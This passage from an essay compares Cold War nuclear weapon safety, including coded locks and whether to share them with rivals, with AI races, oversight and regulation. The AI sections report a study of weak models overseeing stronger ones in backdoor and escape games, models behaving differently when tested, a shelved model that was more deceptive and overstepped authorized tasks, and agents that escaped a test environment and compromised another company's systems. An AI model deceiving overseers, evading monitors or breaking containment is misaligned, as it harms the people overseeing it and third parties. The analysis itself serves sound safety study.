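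Weight was a better reason for delay, but it applied only to insensitive explosive, which holds about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind. In 1983 the Navy chose conventional explosive for the W88 warhead on its Trident II missile. The safer type would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, cutting the range by about 10 percent, or accepting a somewhat smaller explosion. Navy planners also thought the safety gain was minor because submarines operate far from towns. The Navy did have to choose between safety and advantage over the Soviet Union, but it is much harder to justify leaving the links out of older bombs for so long on those grounds.

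Many officials also doubted that the danger was real. By the 1970s, dozens of accidents had caused no nuclear explosion, and according to the National Security Archive, some senior officials used that record to justify more studies and gradual improvement. Anyone who doubted the danger would naturally prefer a new missile to a repair. By Weaver's account, the old fear that an extra safety device might fail in war also slowed approval.

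The rivalry with the Soviet Union created the danger by putting so many sealed weapons on bombers ready to fly. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) also wrote *Nuclear Warhead Safety* as the rivalry faded, and in the full version they argue that the Cold War had given military performance priority over safety. The timing fits, since safety got more attention as pressure from the rival fell. But the press and Congress were pushing in the same months, and new computer calculations had just made some weapons look more dangerous, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Rivalry also can't explain why Sandia's managers worried about admitting a mistake.

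This history counts against the view that governments in a race protect themselves. Goldsboro is in the United States, and most of the people at risk from bombers on American runways were Americans. Many of the older weapons never got a refit. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, a few years after the Cold War, says that retiring weapons resolved most of the panel's concerns.

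### Safety or luck

Defenders of the old arsenal can fairly point out that no American nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. The Los Alamos Study Group adds that nobody is known to have been injured by a nuclear weapon in an accident, with the possible exception of cleanup crews. It argues that upgrades bought far less safety per dollar than other government spending. This argument is reasonable for the smaller, newer arsenal of the 1990s, but it is weaker as a defense of keeping older weapons on alert in the 1970s, when nobody could calculate their risk.

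The clean record is also much weaker evidence than it seems. If something hasn't happened in 100 similar trials, one can be 95 percent confident only that its chance is below about 3 percent per trial. Confirming a limit of one in a million this way would take about three million accidents. The six detonations at Palomares and Thule are even weaker evidence by themselves. If each had a 39 percent chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of the six did. Confidence in one-point safety has to come mainly from tests and calculations.

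Many of the early accidents didn't test the safeguards against a nuclear explosion, because the nuclear material wasn't in the bomb. In the others, skill and luck both played a part. Engineers had designed the bombs at Palomares and Thule not to produce a nuclear explosion if their high explosive detonated at a single point. At Goldsboro, a safety switch worked as intended in one bomb, while in the other the crash armed the switch but also happened to break it.

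In the late 1980s, faster computers let physicists simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions instead of two. They found that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than they had believed. No accident had exposed the error in the older calculations. In a report to the House Armed Services Committee, Drell and his colleagues called the system's record "successful—and lucky", and warned against treating it as a reason to leave things as they were.

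## When rivals shared safety technology, and when they did not

In September 1962 American generals were still arguing privately against putting coded locks on their nuclear weapons. That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan, hoping Soviet officials would adopt the idea. The Cuban missile crisis had ended only weeks earlier, but the United States had a selfish reason to want Soviet weapons locked too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed as many Americans as one acting under orders.

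The United States has helped some rivals protect their nuclear weapons and turned others away. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses archives and 20 interviews to examine why. He compares four cases: the Soviet Union in 1961–63, China in the 1990s, Pakistan from 1998 to 2003, and Russia from 1994 to 2007.

Ding argues that whether rivals share safety technology depends on how complex it is. Complex safety devices require tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Rivals' experts will work together that closely only if they trust each other, and trust takes years to build.

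The strong and weak links in American warheads show why a written description might not be enough. Anyone can explain the principle in a paragraph, but it is much harder to tell whether the links would fail in the right order in a particular warhead. Even Sandia's engineers learned how heat affected their own designs only by testing them. A foreign engineer who wanted their advice would have to show them the warhead's layout, and they would have to reveal something about how American warheads behave. Each side would give the other information that could be useful in a war.

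### Telling the Soviet Union about the locks

The first American lock was much simpler, and the Soviet Union, which had put a man in orbit, could build something similar without American help. Soviet officials could still learn from McNaughton's speech that the Americans considered unauthorized use a serious danger and were willing to risk some readiness to prevent it.

Besides the speech, Ding traces the idea through a meeting in Chicago and one at Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs could talk without representing their governments. These informal contacts suited a message that would have been awkward to deliver officially. An American diplomat who urged the Soviet Union to lock up its weapons would have implied that it couldn't control its own officers and invited questions about American ones.

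It's uncertain whether any of this changed Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union later added coded blocks of its own, as one would expect if the message had got through. But it needed them anyway once it kept missiles on alert with warheads attached, and Soviet engineers could easily have thought of a code themselves.

The Soviets reportedly replied to the American offer of 1971 that people watching other people worked better, which makes a strong American influence in the early 1960s less likely. The reply doesn't rule out that influence, since Soviet officials might have concealed locks they already had or accepted the idea later. Only Soviet design papers or the engineers' memories could settle the question. For now, the case is good evidence that a state will share a safety idea with a bitter rival, but weak evidence that sharing it made the rival safer.

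### China's requests

China asked for help with locks before the period Ding studies. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a retired director of Los Alamos who had shown Congress an early model of the American lock, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He was the first Westerner to see it, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. His hosts gave him free access to the base and asked for help with permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

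The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor reason to refuse to share weapon locks with China. It bars nuclear powers from helping other countries make nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear power under the treaty because it first tested a weapon in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. The treaty also bars nuclear powers from giving a nuclear weapon to anyone, but a lock isn't a weapon. American secrecy law was probably a bigger obstacle.

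Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, tried again in 1994. He and his colleagues had concluded that China built its warheads mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through strict handling. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive explosive, so a crash or fire might have had much worse results than the Palomares crash did. When Hecker's team visited the main Chinese weapons laboratory that October, their hosts said they were particularly interested in collaborating on the safety and security of the weapons themselves.

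Hecker wanted to begin with basic science and move to weapon safety once the two sides trusted each other, which is close to the process Ding describes. Many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department restricted the program to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Under these rules, Hecker writes, the American laboratories lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons scientists.

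The program ended in 1999, when a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories. A few years later, the general in charge of China's weapons research said he would resume contact if an American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree on "legal" but not on "beneficial", and the laboratories never resumed the program.

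American and Chinese specialists did cooperate on simpler protections. In 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing how to guard and keep track of nuclear material, and before the 2008 Olympics they improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive sources. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, says competition between the two countries has since derailed official work on nuclear security, although experts from both still met near Beijing in July 2026.

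China may have protected its warheads despite the American refusal to help. Hecker's team thought in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with locks, and China said it had used insensitive explosive in its last nuclear test, in July 1996. Nobody outside China can say how much sooner such improvements would have come with American help.

### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan first tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize one, and they debated giving Pakistan permissive action links but decided against it. Some officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, according to the NZ Herald's summary of a 2007 New York Times report. Legal restrictions were also an obstacle. They were a better reason for refusing Pakistan than for refusing China, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation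 Treaty doesn't count Pakistan as a nuclear power.

Pakistani officials suspected that American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable the weapons, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The suspicion was reasonable, because a lock that can keep a weapon from arming already does much of what a kill switch would do, and a buyer who can't inspect every component has to trust the seller about the rest. Letting Americans design a lock for a Pakistani warhead would also have required Pakistan to show them the warhead.

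The United States did give Pakistan simpler help, spending almost $100 million over about six years. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, lists fences, intrusion detectors, identification systems, helicopters and night-vision goggles. None of these required either country to explain how its weapons worked. Pakistan still limited what the Americans could see, and Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) notes a debate over whether its reluctance had made the program less effective. The foreign ministry called the Times report distorted and said Pakistan's "red lines" had always been clear, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007).

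The help seems to have been worthwhile. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, judged that American assistance had left the arsenal largely safe and secure in peacetime. In a crisis, though, Pakistan might move its warheads to the forces that would fire them. Fences would no longer protect the warheads, and coded locks would be most useful then.

The United States went much further with Russia. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union dissolved, and started joint work in basic science. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let their specialists trade unclassified technical information on how to keep warheads safe and secure, including while taking them apart. The agreement ran until 2007. Ding sees this as the case in which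 experts trusted each other enough to share complex knowledge.

The Russian exchange also had advantages over the Chinese one that had little to do with trust. Russia's laboratories were short of money, and the American government was afraid that weapons, materials or unpaid scientists would end up in the wrong hands. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China but didn't find it. American officials therefore had a more urgent reason to help Russia than to help China, and Russian officials had a more urgent reason to accept help than Chinese officials did.

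### Reasons to refuse

The simplest argument for sharing safety technology is that an accidental or unauthorized explosion in a rival's arsenal could start a war that kills your own people. There are several arguments against sharing, some much better than others.

One objection to sharing safety technology is that it rewards a country for getting the bomb. If the United States had given Pakistan advanced locks soon after its first tests, other governments might have concluded that a new nuclear power quickly gains acceptance and technical support. But it's hard to imagine a government building nuclear weapons to get locks for them. The same objection would also apply to the nearly $100 million the United States spent on protecting Pakistan's arsenal in other ways, including with fences and helicopters.

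A more serious worry is that a country with a safer arsenal will take more risks with it. Outside analysts generally think Pakistan has kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which protects against unauthorized use about as well as a lock does. With good locks, its generals might feel able to keep warheads on missiles, ready to fire. American officers seem to have accepted locks partly because they could then move small weapons closer to the front.

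The usual reply is that states change how they deploy their weapons for military reasons, whether or not they have locks. For a state that will put its missiles on alert anyway, as the Soviet Union did, a lock is a clear gain. Whether the objection holds depends on what the rival would do without help, which could well differ between the Soviet Union in 1963 and Pakistan in 2001.

Sharing might also expose weaknesses in a country's own weapons or help its rival build better ones. An enemy who knows how a lock works may look for a way around it, though a good lock should remain secure as long as the code is secret, even if the enemy has the drawings. Explaining later American locks could still reveal much of the weapon's design, because they sit so deep inside it.

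China's last nuclear tests show how closely safety and military advantage can be connected. In October 1994 Hecker's hosts told him that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out a test that same week without telling him. According to Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whom Hecker cites, that test demonstrated the principles of a new generation of warheads that later let China put several on one missile. The Chinese scientists may have been telling the truth, because the later tests did include safer explosive. But an American who had helped them with safety in those years could not have been sure that the help would improve only safety.

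Sharing only the idea, as McNaughton did, avoids most of this danger, but for complex devices the idea is the least useful part to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses the example of the locks to give a similar warning about working with China on AI.

The last objection is that a president who helps a rival protect its nuclear weapons gives political opponents an easy line of attack. The Cox committee's Republicans wanted to blame the Clinton administration for letting China get American technology. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed in 1999 that Chinese spies had obtained warhead secrets, but said contacts between laboratories could still be valuable for safety. Congress ignored that advice. The spying accusations also hurt Hecker's Chinese colleagues, who told him that even friends and relatives had come to believe their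 achievements were stolen.

Governments can avoid the political damage by keeping the help secret, as the Bush administration did with Pakistan. The New York Times knew about parts of that program for more than three years but held the story after officials argued that publishing it could endanger the work. CJR (2007), a journalism review, asked why the paper hadn't told its readers sooner. Secrecy may well have protected the program, but it also kept Americans from debating whether physical security measures such as fences were enough.

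### Trust, hostility or experience

Ding's theory fits the four cases well, but so does at least one other explanation.

| Country | What it could have learned | Contact between experts | Nuclear experience | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | The idea of a simple lock | Occasional meetings | Large | Shared the idea |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks, safer warheads | Promising, then cut short | Small | Refused, but helped guard materials |
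| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern locks | Little | Very small | Refused, but helped guard sites |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Safer handling of warheads | Close | Large | Exchanged unclassified information |

Political hostility can't explain all four cases, though it is the obvious alternative explanation for China. The United States told the Soviet Union about its locks just after the two had come close to nuclear war. It refused China in the early 1980s, when the two countries were cooperating against the Soviet Union. By late 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell was calling relations with China the best since Nixon's first visit, but the two countries' weapons laboratories still couldn't resume work together.

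Suspicion in Washington nevertheless explains a lot of what happened in the 1990s. By Hecker's account, the scientists got on well and wanted to do more, but officials narrowed the program, which weakened the ties. If so, politics came first and the lack of trust followed. Ding could answer that a longer history of joint work might have reassured the officials or survived the Cox report. But the Russian program started similarly, and the main early difference was how much freedom the two governments gave it.

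Nuclear experience fits the table as well as trust does. The United States shared with the two states that had large, well-tested arsenals and refused the two that didn't. Hecker points out that the Americans and Russians worked as peers, having conducted 1,054 and 715 nuclear tests respectively, while China had conducted only about 45 and had more to learn. A peer gains little military advantage from discussing safety, but a less experienced state might gain a lot, which gives officials a reason to refuse however well the scientists know each other.

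The exchange with Russia was also easier to achieve than what China and Pakistan wanted, because it involved trading unclassified information rather than supplying a working lock. It does not show that the United States would have given Russia a lock.

Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially when the same country decided whether to share in all of them. American secrecy law, party politics and fear of espionage may have affected the results in ways that would not apply to another state. A better test would be a country with less nuclear experience whose scientists the Americans trusted. France is a candidate, since the Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) mentions earlier American help to France on delicate points of nuclear security. That help is evidence against the idea that the United States helps only its peers. But France was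 an ally, so its case provides little evidence about what trust between scientists can achieve when their governments are enemies.

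## What carries over to AI

Governments owned the bombs, missiles and spacecraft in this history and largely decided who could learn about them. But private companies build most of the leading AI models and sell access to the public. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who obtains them can copy them like any other file. A coded lock added nothing to a bomb's yield, whereas work that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too.

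People debating AI draw lessons from the older programs. Some want AI companies to calculate the worst case before they build. Others warn that states in a race neglect safety, look for an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, or trust that engineers will learn from accidents what to fix. Each lesson depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

### A Compton constant

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, urged AI companies to follow the example of the physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the air. He wanted the companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). His own figure was 90 percent. He argued that if several companies agreed on a number, governments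 would find the political will to set international safety rules.

The name refers to Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, which probably never came from a calculation. The number has also changed in retelling. The Guardian gives it as one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which Tegmark and three students proposed the constant, calls the story apocryphal and gives the limit as three in 100,000, which is 90 times the Guardian's figure.

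Engels and colleagues treat the control of AI as a game. A weaker, trusted model tries to catch a stronger one that is trying to get away with something. They rate the players on the Elo scale used in chess, in which the overseer's chance depends on how far its rating is below its opponent's:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 400 points, the chance is 1 in 11. The trusted model can instead check a model slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step has to work, so three steps with an 80 percent chance each will all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

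Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games and measured how their skill at each rose with general ability. They then estimated how often the best chain of overseers would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
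| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Tegmark's 90 percent is close to the failure rates in the last two games, but those games are a weak basis for a claim about real superintelligence. In Wargames, one model described how it would escape, another described how it would respond, and a third made up what happened. The same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, appeared in 12 percent of the third model's stories. More capable models were no better at escaping, which may reflect the third model's habits more than the difficulty of a real escape. Engels and colleagues recognize that the games are simplified and that estimating the real risk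 would require more realistic ones.

Even much better games would lack the main strength of the ignition calculation, which set an upper limit on the danger. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate that limit because nuclei can't fuse more often than they collide. AI researchers can copy part of this method by assuming, as in these games, that a model always tries to escape, but they have no comparable limit on what a far more capable model could do. The curves in the paper are fitted to models such as GPT-4o, which are much weaker than those of late 2026, and no known law requires the curves to continue.

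Mathematical proof would come closer to a real limit. Engineers can sometimes prove that software meets a specification, but Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged such methods inadequate for language models and for complex agents that deal with people. Someone would also have to define loss of control, which is much harder than specifying that the atmosphere must not ignite.

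Without a theory that sets a limit, estimates depend mainly on judgment, and they vary widely. Engels and colleagues report that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considered the risk negligible, while Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, thought it high enough to expect loss of control. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that such figures alarmed a much wider public in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher published a resignation post.

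A rough estimate could still be useful if a company said in advance what level of risk would make it stop. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) discusses one such limit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 percent chance that AI development causes human extinction, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. His limit is more than 6,000 times Compton's supposed limit.

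Häggström warns against applying a limit like this to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly below half. Atmospheric ignition was different, because if one bomb of a given kind couldn't ignite the air, no other bomb of that kind could. AI probably falls in between. If the danger depends largely on whether a particular training method works, several safe releases are some evidence that it does, and the risks don't add up as fast as independent ones would. That evidence weakens each time the models become much more capable.

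Häggström also compares the ignition report with the safety section of OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. Both found disaster unlikely and asked for more research, and in both cases, he writes, the project went ahead anyway. The comparison is unfair to the physicists in one respect, since they wrote their report the year after Trinity. But it identifies a weakness in OpenAI's evidence, which came from testing what the model could do. No set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter. Testing AI also poses a problem that the physicists did not face with nitrogen. More recent models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out.

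Nielsen uses Castle Bravo to make a different objection. Physicists got the ignition question right and the lithium question wrong, and Nielsen is glad the mistake wasn't about ignition. Teller had at least thought of ignition, so people could check it, whereas Bravo's designers were sure that lithium-7 would do nothing. Nielsen worries that superintelligence will discover many dangerous things "latent in nature", such as ways to make deadly viruses, much faster than societies can prepare for them. A Compton constant would leave these dangers out because it covers only the chance that people lose control of the AI itself.

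The Bravo test is a good argument against relying on a single number, but it also gives some reason for hope, because the forecasters could have found their own mistake about fallout by taking seriously the warning they had received about the top of the cloud. An AI company that can't calculate its worst case can still keep a list of objections its staff have dismissed and pay outsiders to pursue them.

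### Whether a race makes AI more dangerous

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing to build such AI are also reasons not to race.

People who want the United States to race generally believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument. If it's true, a rival that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centers before the work is finished. The system would also be stronger than its owner's army, so losing control of it would be disastrous. Yet gaining a decisive advantage requires progress too fast for rivals to keep up, which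 leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. If rivals can steal the work, as Soviet spies did from the Manhattan Project, the leader gains little by racing. Security good enough to stop them would give them more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let q be the chance that the rival will hold back. A country's expected scores are then:

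holding back: 10q

racing: 2q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + q

Holding back is better if q is more than 1 in 9, so a country needs only a little confidence that its rival will hold back too. But that threshold depends on giving winning alone a score of only 2. If the score were 9, a country would have to think its rival more likely than not to hold back. Someone who expects to be able to control superintelligence will give it a score close to 9. So the disagreement is mostly about how bad winning alone would be, which history can't settle.

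*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could also reduce the danger of an attack by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. McNaughton's 1962 speech about coded locks was a small, similar gesture, but the Americans gave up almost nothing by making it. A rival would find it much harder to believe a promise not to use a decisive advantage.

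Aschenbrenner answers such worries by arguing that a leading country could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the leader would first have to want to, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. Earlier American leads are not encouraging either, since they didn't prevent Slotin's death or get real launch codes into the Minuteman system sooner. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical objection, telling Lawfare that competition with China had become so close that the United States could no longer count on a substantial lead.

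In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that no one can win the AI race. The Moon race had a finish line, but companies and countries will keep competing in AI whoever is ahead. Arbel and Tokson also argue that leaders' advances help their rivals catch up. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

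If a lead lasts only a few months, a country gains less by cutting corners to get one. A short lead also weakens Aschenbrenner's plan, because there is less lead to use up. AI that improves AI could let a small lead grow. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of chips and electricity to limit this, which is less convincing than their other arguments. They may be right, but Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this feedback loop may already have begun, since AI agents now do much of the work of building new AI.

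The race can do harm even without a finish line. The missile gap was imaginary, but it still influenced what Americans built. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying, at least publicly, to reach superintelligence first, and they note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies. They worry that talk of a race could provoke China into joining one. Arbel and Tokson describe the same danger and add that a race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

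They also quote Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. The order is more direct evidence than anything in the published record of Apollo 1, because in it a senior official openly accepts a safety risk in exchange for speed. But it doesn't mention any skipped test, so it is clearer evidence of that attitude than of its effect.

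### Companies and governments under pressure

Most of the pressure on AI developers comes from customers, investors and other companies rather than from a foreign government. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when a failure hurts the customer quickly and visibly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay began repeating racial slurs soon after its release in 2016, and the embarrassment encouraged later companies to train their models to avoid such language. Markets do much worse when harm appears slowly, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with air pollution. The state programs showed a similar pattern when Groves took more care over Oppenheimer's flights than over the ranchers near Trinity.

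OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a company in a close race can still give up a planned release date. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks its users had authorized. Mishin, by contrast, went ahead with Komarov's Soyuz flight after three failed tests.

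The case is weaker evidence about the worst dangers. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so withholding the earlier one probably delayed the company by only weeks. Customers would also have noticed a model that deceived them, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold it. And a company can still use a withheld model internally, where outsiders are less likely to see it fail.

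A national government can also lose by being careless, even if it seems to have less reason to care about customers. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that the winner in AI will be whoever keeps the most benefit after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 of them to accidents. A second country starts two years later, gains 90 and loses 10. The first country nets 60 a year and the second 80, so the second catches up in total net benefit eight years after the first started. The Soyuz 1 crash similarly delayed the Soviet program by far more time than skipping the test had saved.

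Jackson, a researcher at RAND, writes about accidents that a country can survive, such as AI agents deleting a company's software or disrupting its services. The argument does not apply to a disaster that ends the competition. It also holds only if the careless country suffers the harm from its own accidents, and a virus or a runaway computer program might do most of its damage abroad.

Many people inside AI companies want outsiders to slow them down. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block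 risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could not have published such a letter, and Rotblat had to keep quiet about why he left. In that respect, AI companies are much more open than the Manhattan Project was. The employees' request makes sense if their companies face something like the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. David Sacks, an adviser to President Donald Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks could be right even if the companies do face that dilemma, since a rule can make everyone safer and still be easiest for the largest companies to follow.

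If rivals are four months behind, as DeepSeek was with its answer to o1, a wait of 60 to 90 days that applied only to American companies would use up half to three-quarters of their lead. This makes an agreement with China more valuable, but it doesn't make the wait pointless, because DeepSeek caught up quickly partly as a result of OpenAI releasing its model and showing that the method worked.

In the Cold War programs, safety often depended on outsiders with real authority. Holifield's committee pressed for locks on the weapons in Europe, and the Senate questioned NASA about Apollo 1. A government can play this role for AI more easily if it regulates private companies than if it runs the project itself. Katzke and Futerman also worry that a state project would have to work quickly and in secret, and would leave enormous power with the few people in charge.

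But a government can join the race without owning the companies. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in February 2026 Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and barred the firm and any business that used its products from government contracts. Few companies could ignore pressure like that, whether the government wanted more caution or less.

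The same government has also begun to treat superintelligence as a matter for its intelligence services. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Such a group could find out whether a rival is really racing, which American officials neglected to do in the 1940s. But it would be poorly suited to inspecting safety if it also had to keep the United States ahead.

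### A coded lock for AI

The first permissive action links were easy to share because the idea was simple, the locks gave the Soviet Union little military advantage, and safer Soviet weapons also protected Americans. Sharing AI safety work fairly often protects the country that shares it too, but the work is often complex and often gives the recipient a significant military advantage.

AI safety methods can have side effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, which can make it both less harmful and more useful, but RAND points out that it can also train a model to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks could help train it to do so, and research into how models work internally has suggested more efficient designs. The Chinese military might also use AI in more dangerous places if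 it trusted the AI more, just as a country could be more willing to keep its warheads ready to fire if they had locks.

It's also unclear what an AI lock would control. The closest equivalent to a PAL is security that stops thieves or unauthorized staff from using a model's weights. This could be valuable, but it wouldn't help if an authorized user gave the model an ordinary task and the model did something dangerous. That is more like a plane crash or fire involving a nuclear weapon, in which a coded lock did little good.

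A lock on an AI model also stops working once someone publishes the model's weights. Nielsen cites a group that spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to give far more help with making pandemic viruses. Kennedy could order the military to fit locks to weapons in Europe because the United States still had legal custody of those weapons, but nobody has custody of every copy of a publicly downloadable model.

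Bucknall and colleagues look for work that rivals could share without these problems. They consider whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, reveal other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They compare four areas:

| Area | Example | Main concern | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors could see sensitive equipment | Better |
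| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country could push rules that favor its own firms | Better |
| Infrastructure | Sharing software for safety research | Developers could use it to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons | Testers could reveal security secrets | Harder |

Verification is the most promising of these because it could change how the race works. In the trust dilemma, inspections can give each country a reason to expect the other to hold back. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent. Its members let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved cameras and sensors of limited resolution. An agreement on AI could similarly let inspectors confirm a few facts without seeing a model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a country might hide a flaw in a jointly developed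 system so that it could cheat later. They suggest developing such systems in public and paying people to find flaws.

Locking a weapon with a PAL made it safer even if the other side did nothing, whereas verification does little until there is an agreement to verify. Most of the verification technology also still needed research when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Agreed protocols, such as a shared definition of an incident, are easier to develop, but such a definition doesn't prevent incidents.

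RAND considers nontechnical subjects the safer choice and thinks the United States has something to learn from China, which by early 2025 had three regulations on AI systems, all requiring some form of incident reporting. RAND also recommends that experts start talking well before the countries need to cooperate on anything difficult, and Ding draws the same lesson from the nuclear cases.

RAND argues that secrecy could be useful even if Chinese researchers will soon discover the same techniques, because a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. Arbel and Tokson's examples of rapid copying make this a weaker reason to withhold a safety method that plainly reduces the risk of a global disaster. It may still justify withholding a method that also makes models much more capable, because sharing that method could shorten the time everyone has to prepare.

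### Which failures can teach

Aviation is the usual example of an industry that learns from its accidents. Nielsen says airline deaths per passenger have fallen about 50-fold in the past 50 years. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet, in the 1950s, its manufacturer strengthened the cabin against metal fatigue. Nielsen repeated a popular story that blamed the plane's square windows, then corrected it after a reader objected. An industry can also learn the wrong lesson from a crash unless investigators publish their evidence and others check it.

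The AI industry had its own series of accidents in the summer of 2026. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

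OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and METR, an independent evaluator, published its own investigation the same day. The public therefore had a detailed account within two months. NASA took about ten weeks to report on Apollo 1, and the Soviet press took 29 years to describe the R-16 explosion. Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI and METR reports, along with one from the AI Security Institute, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn the rewards their training taught them to seek.

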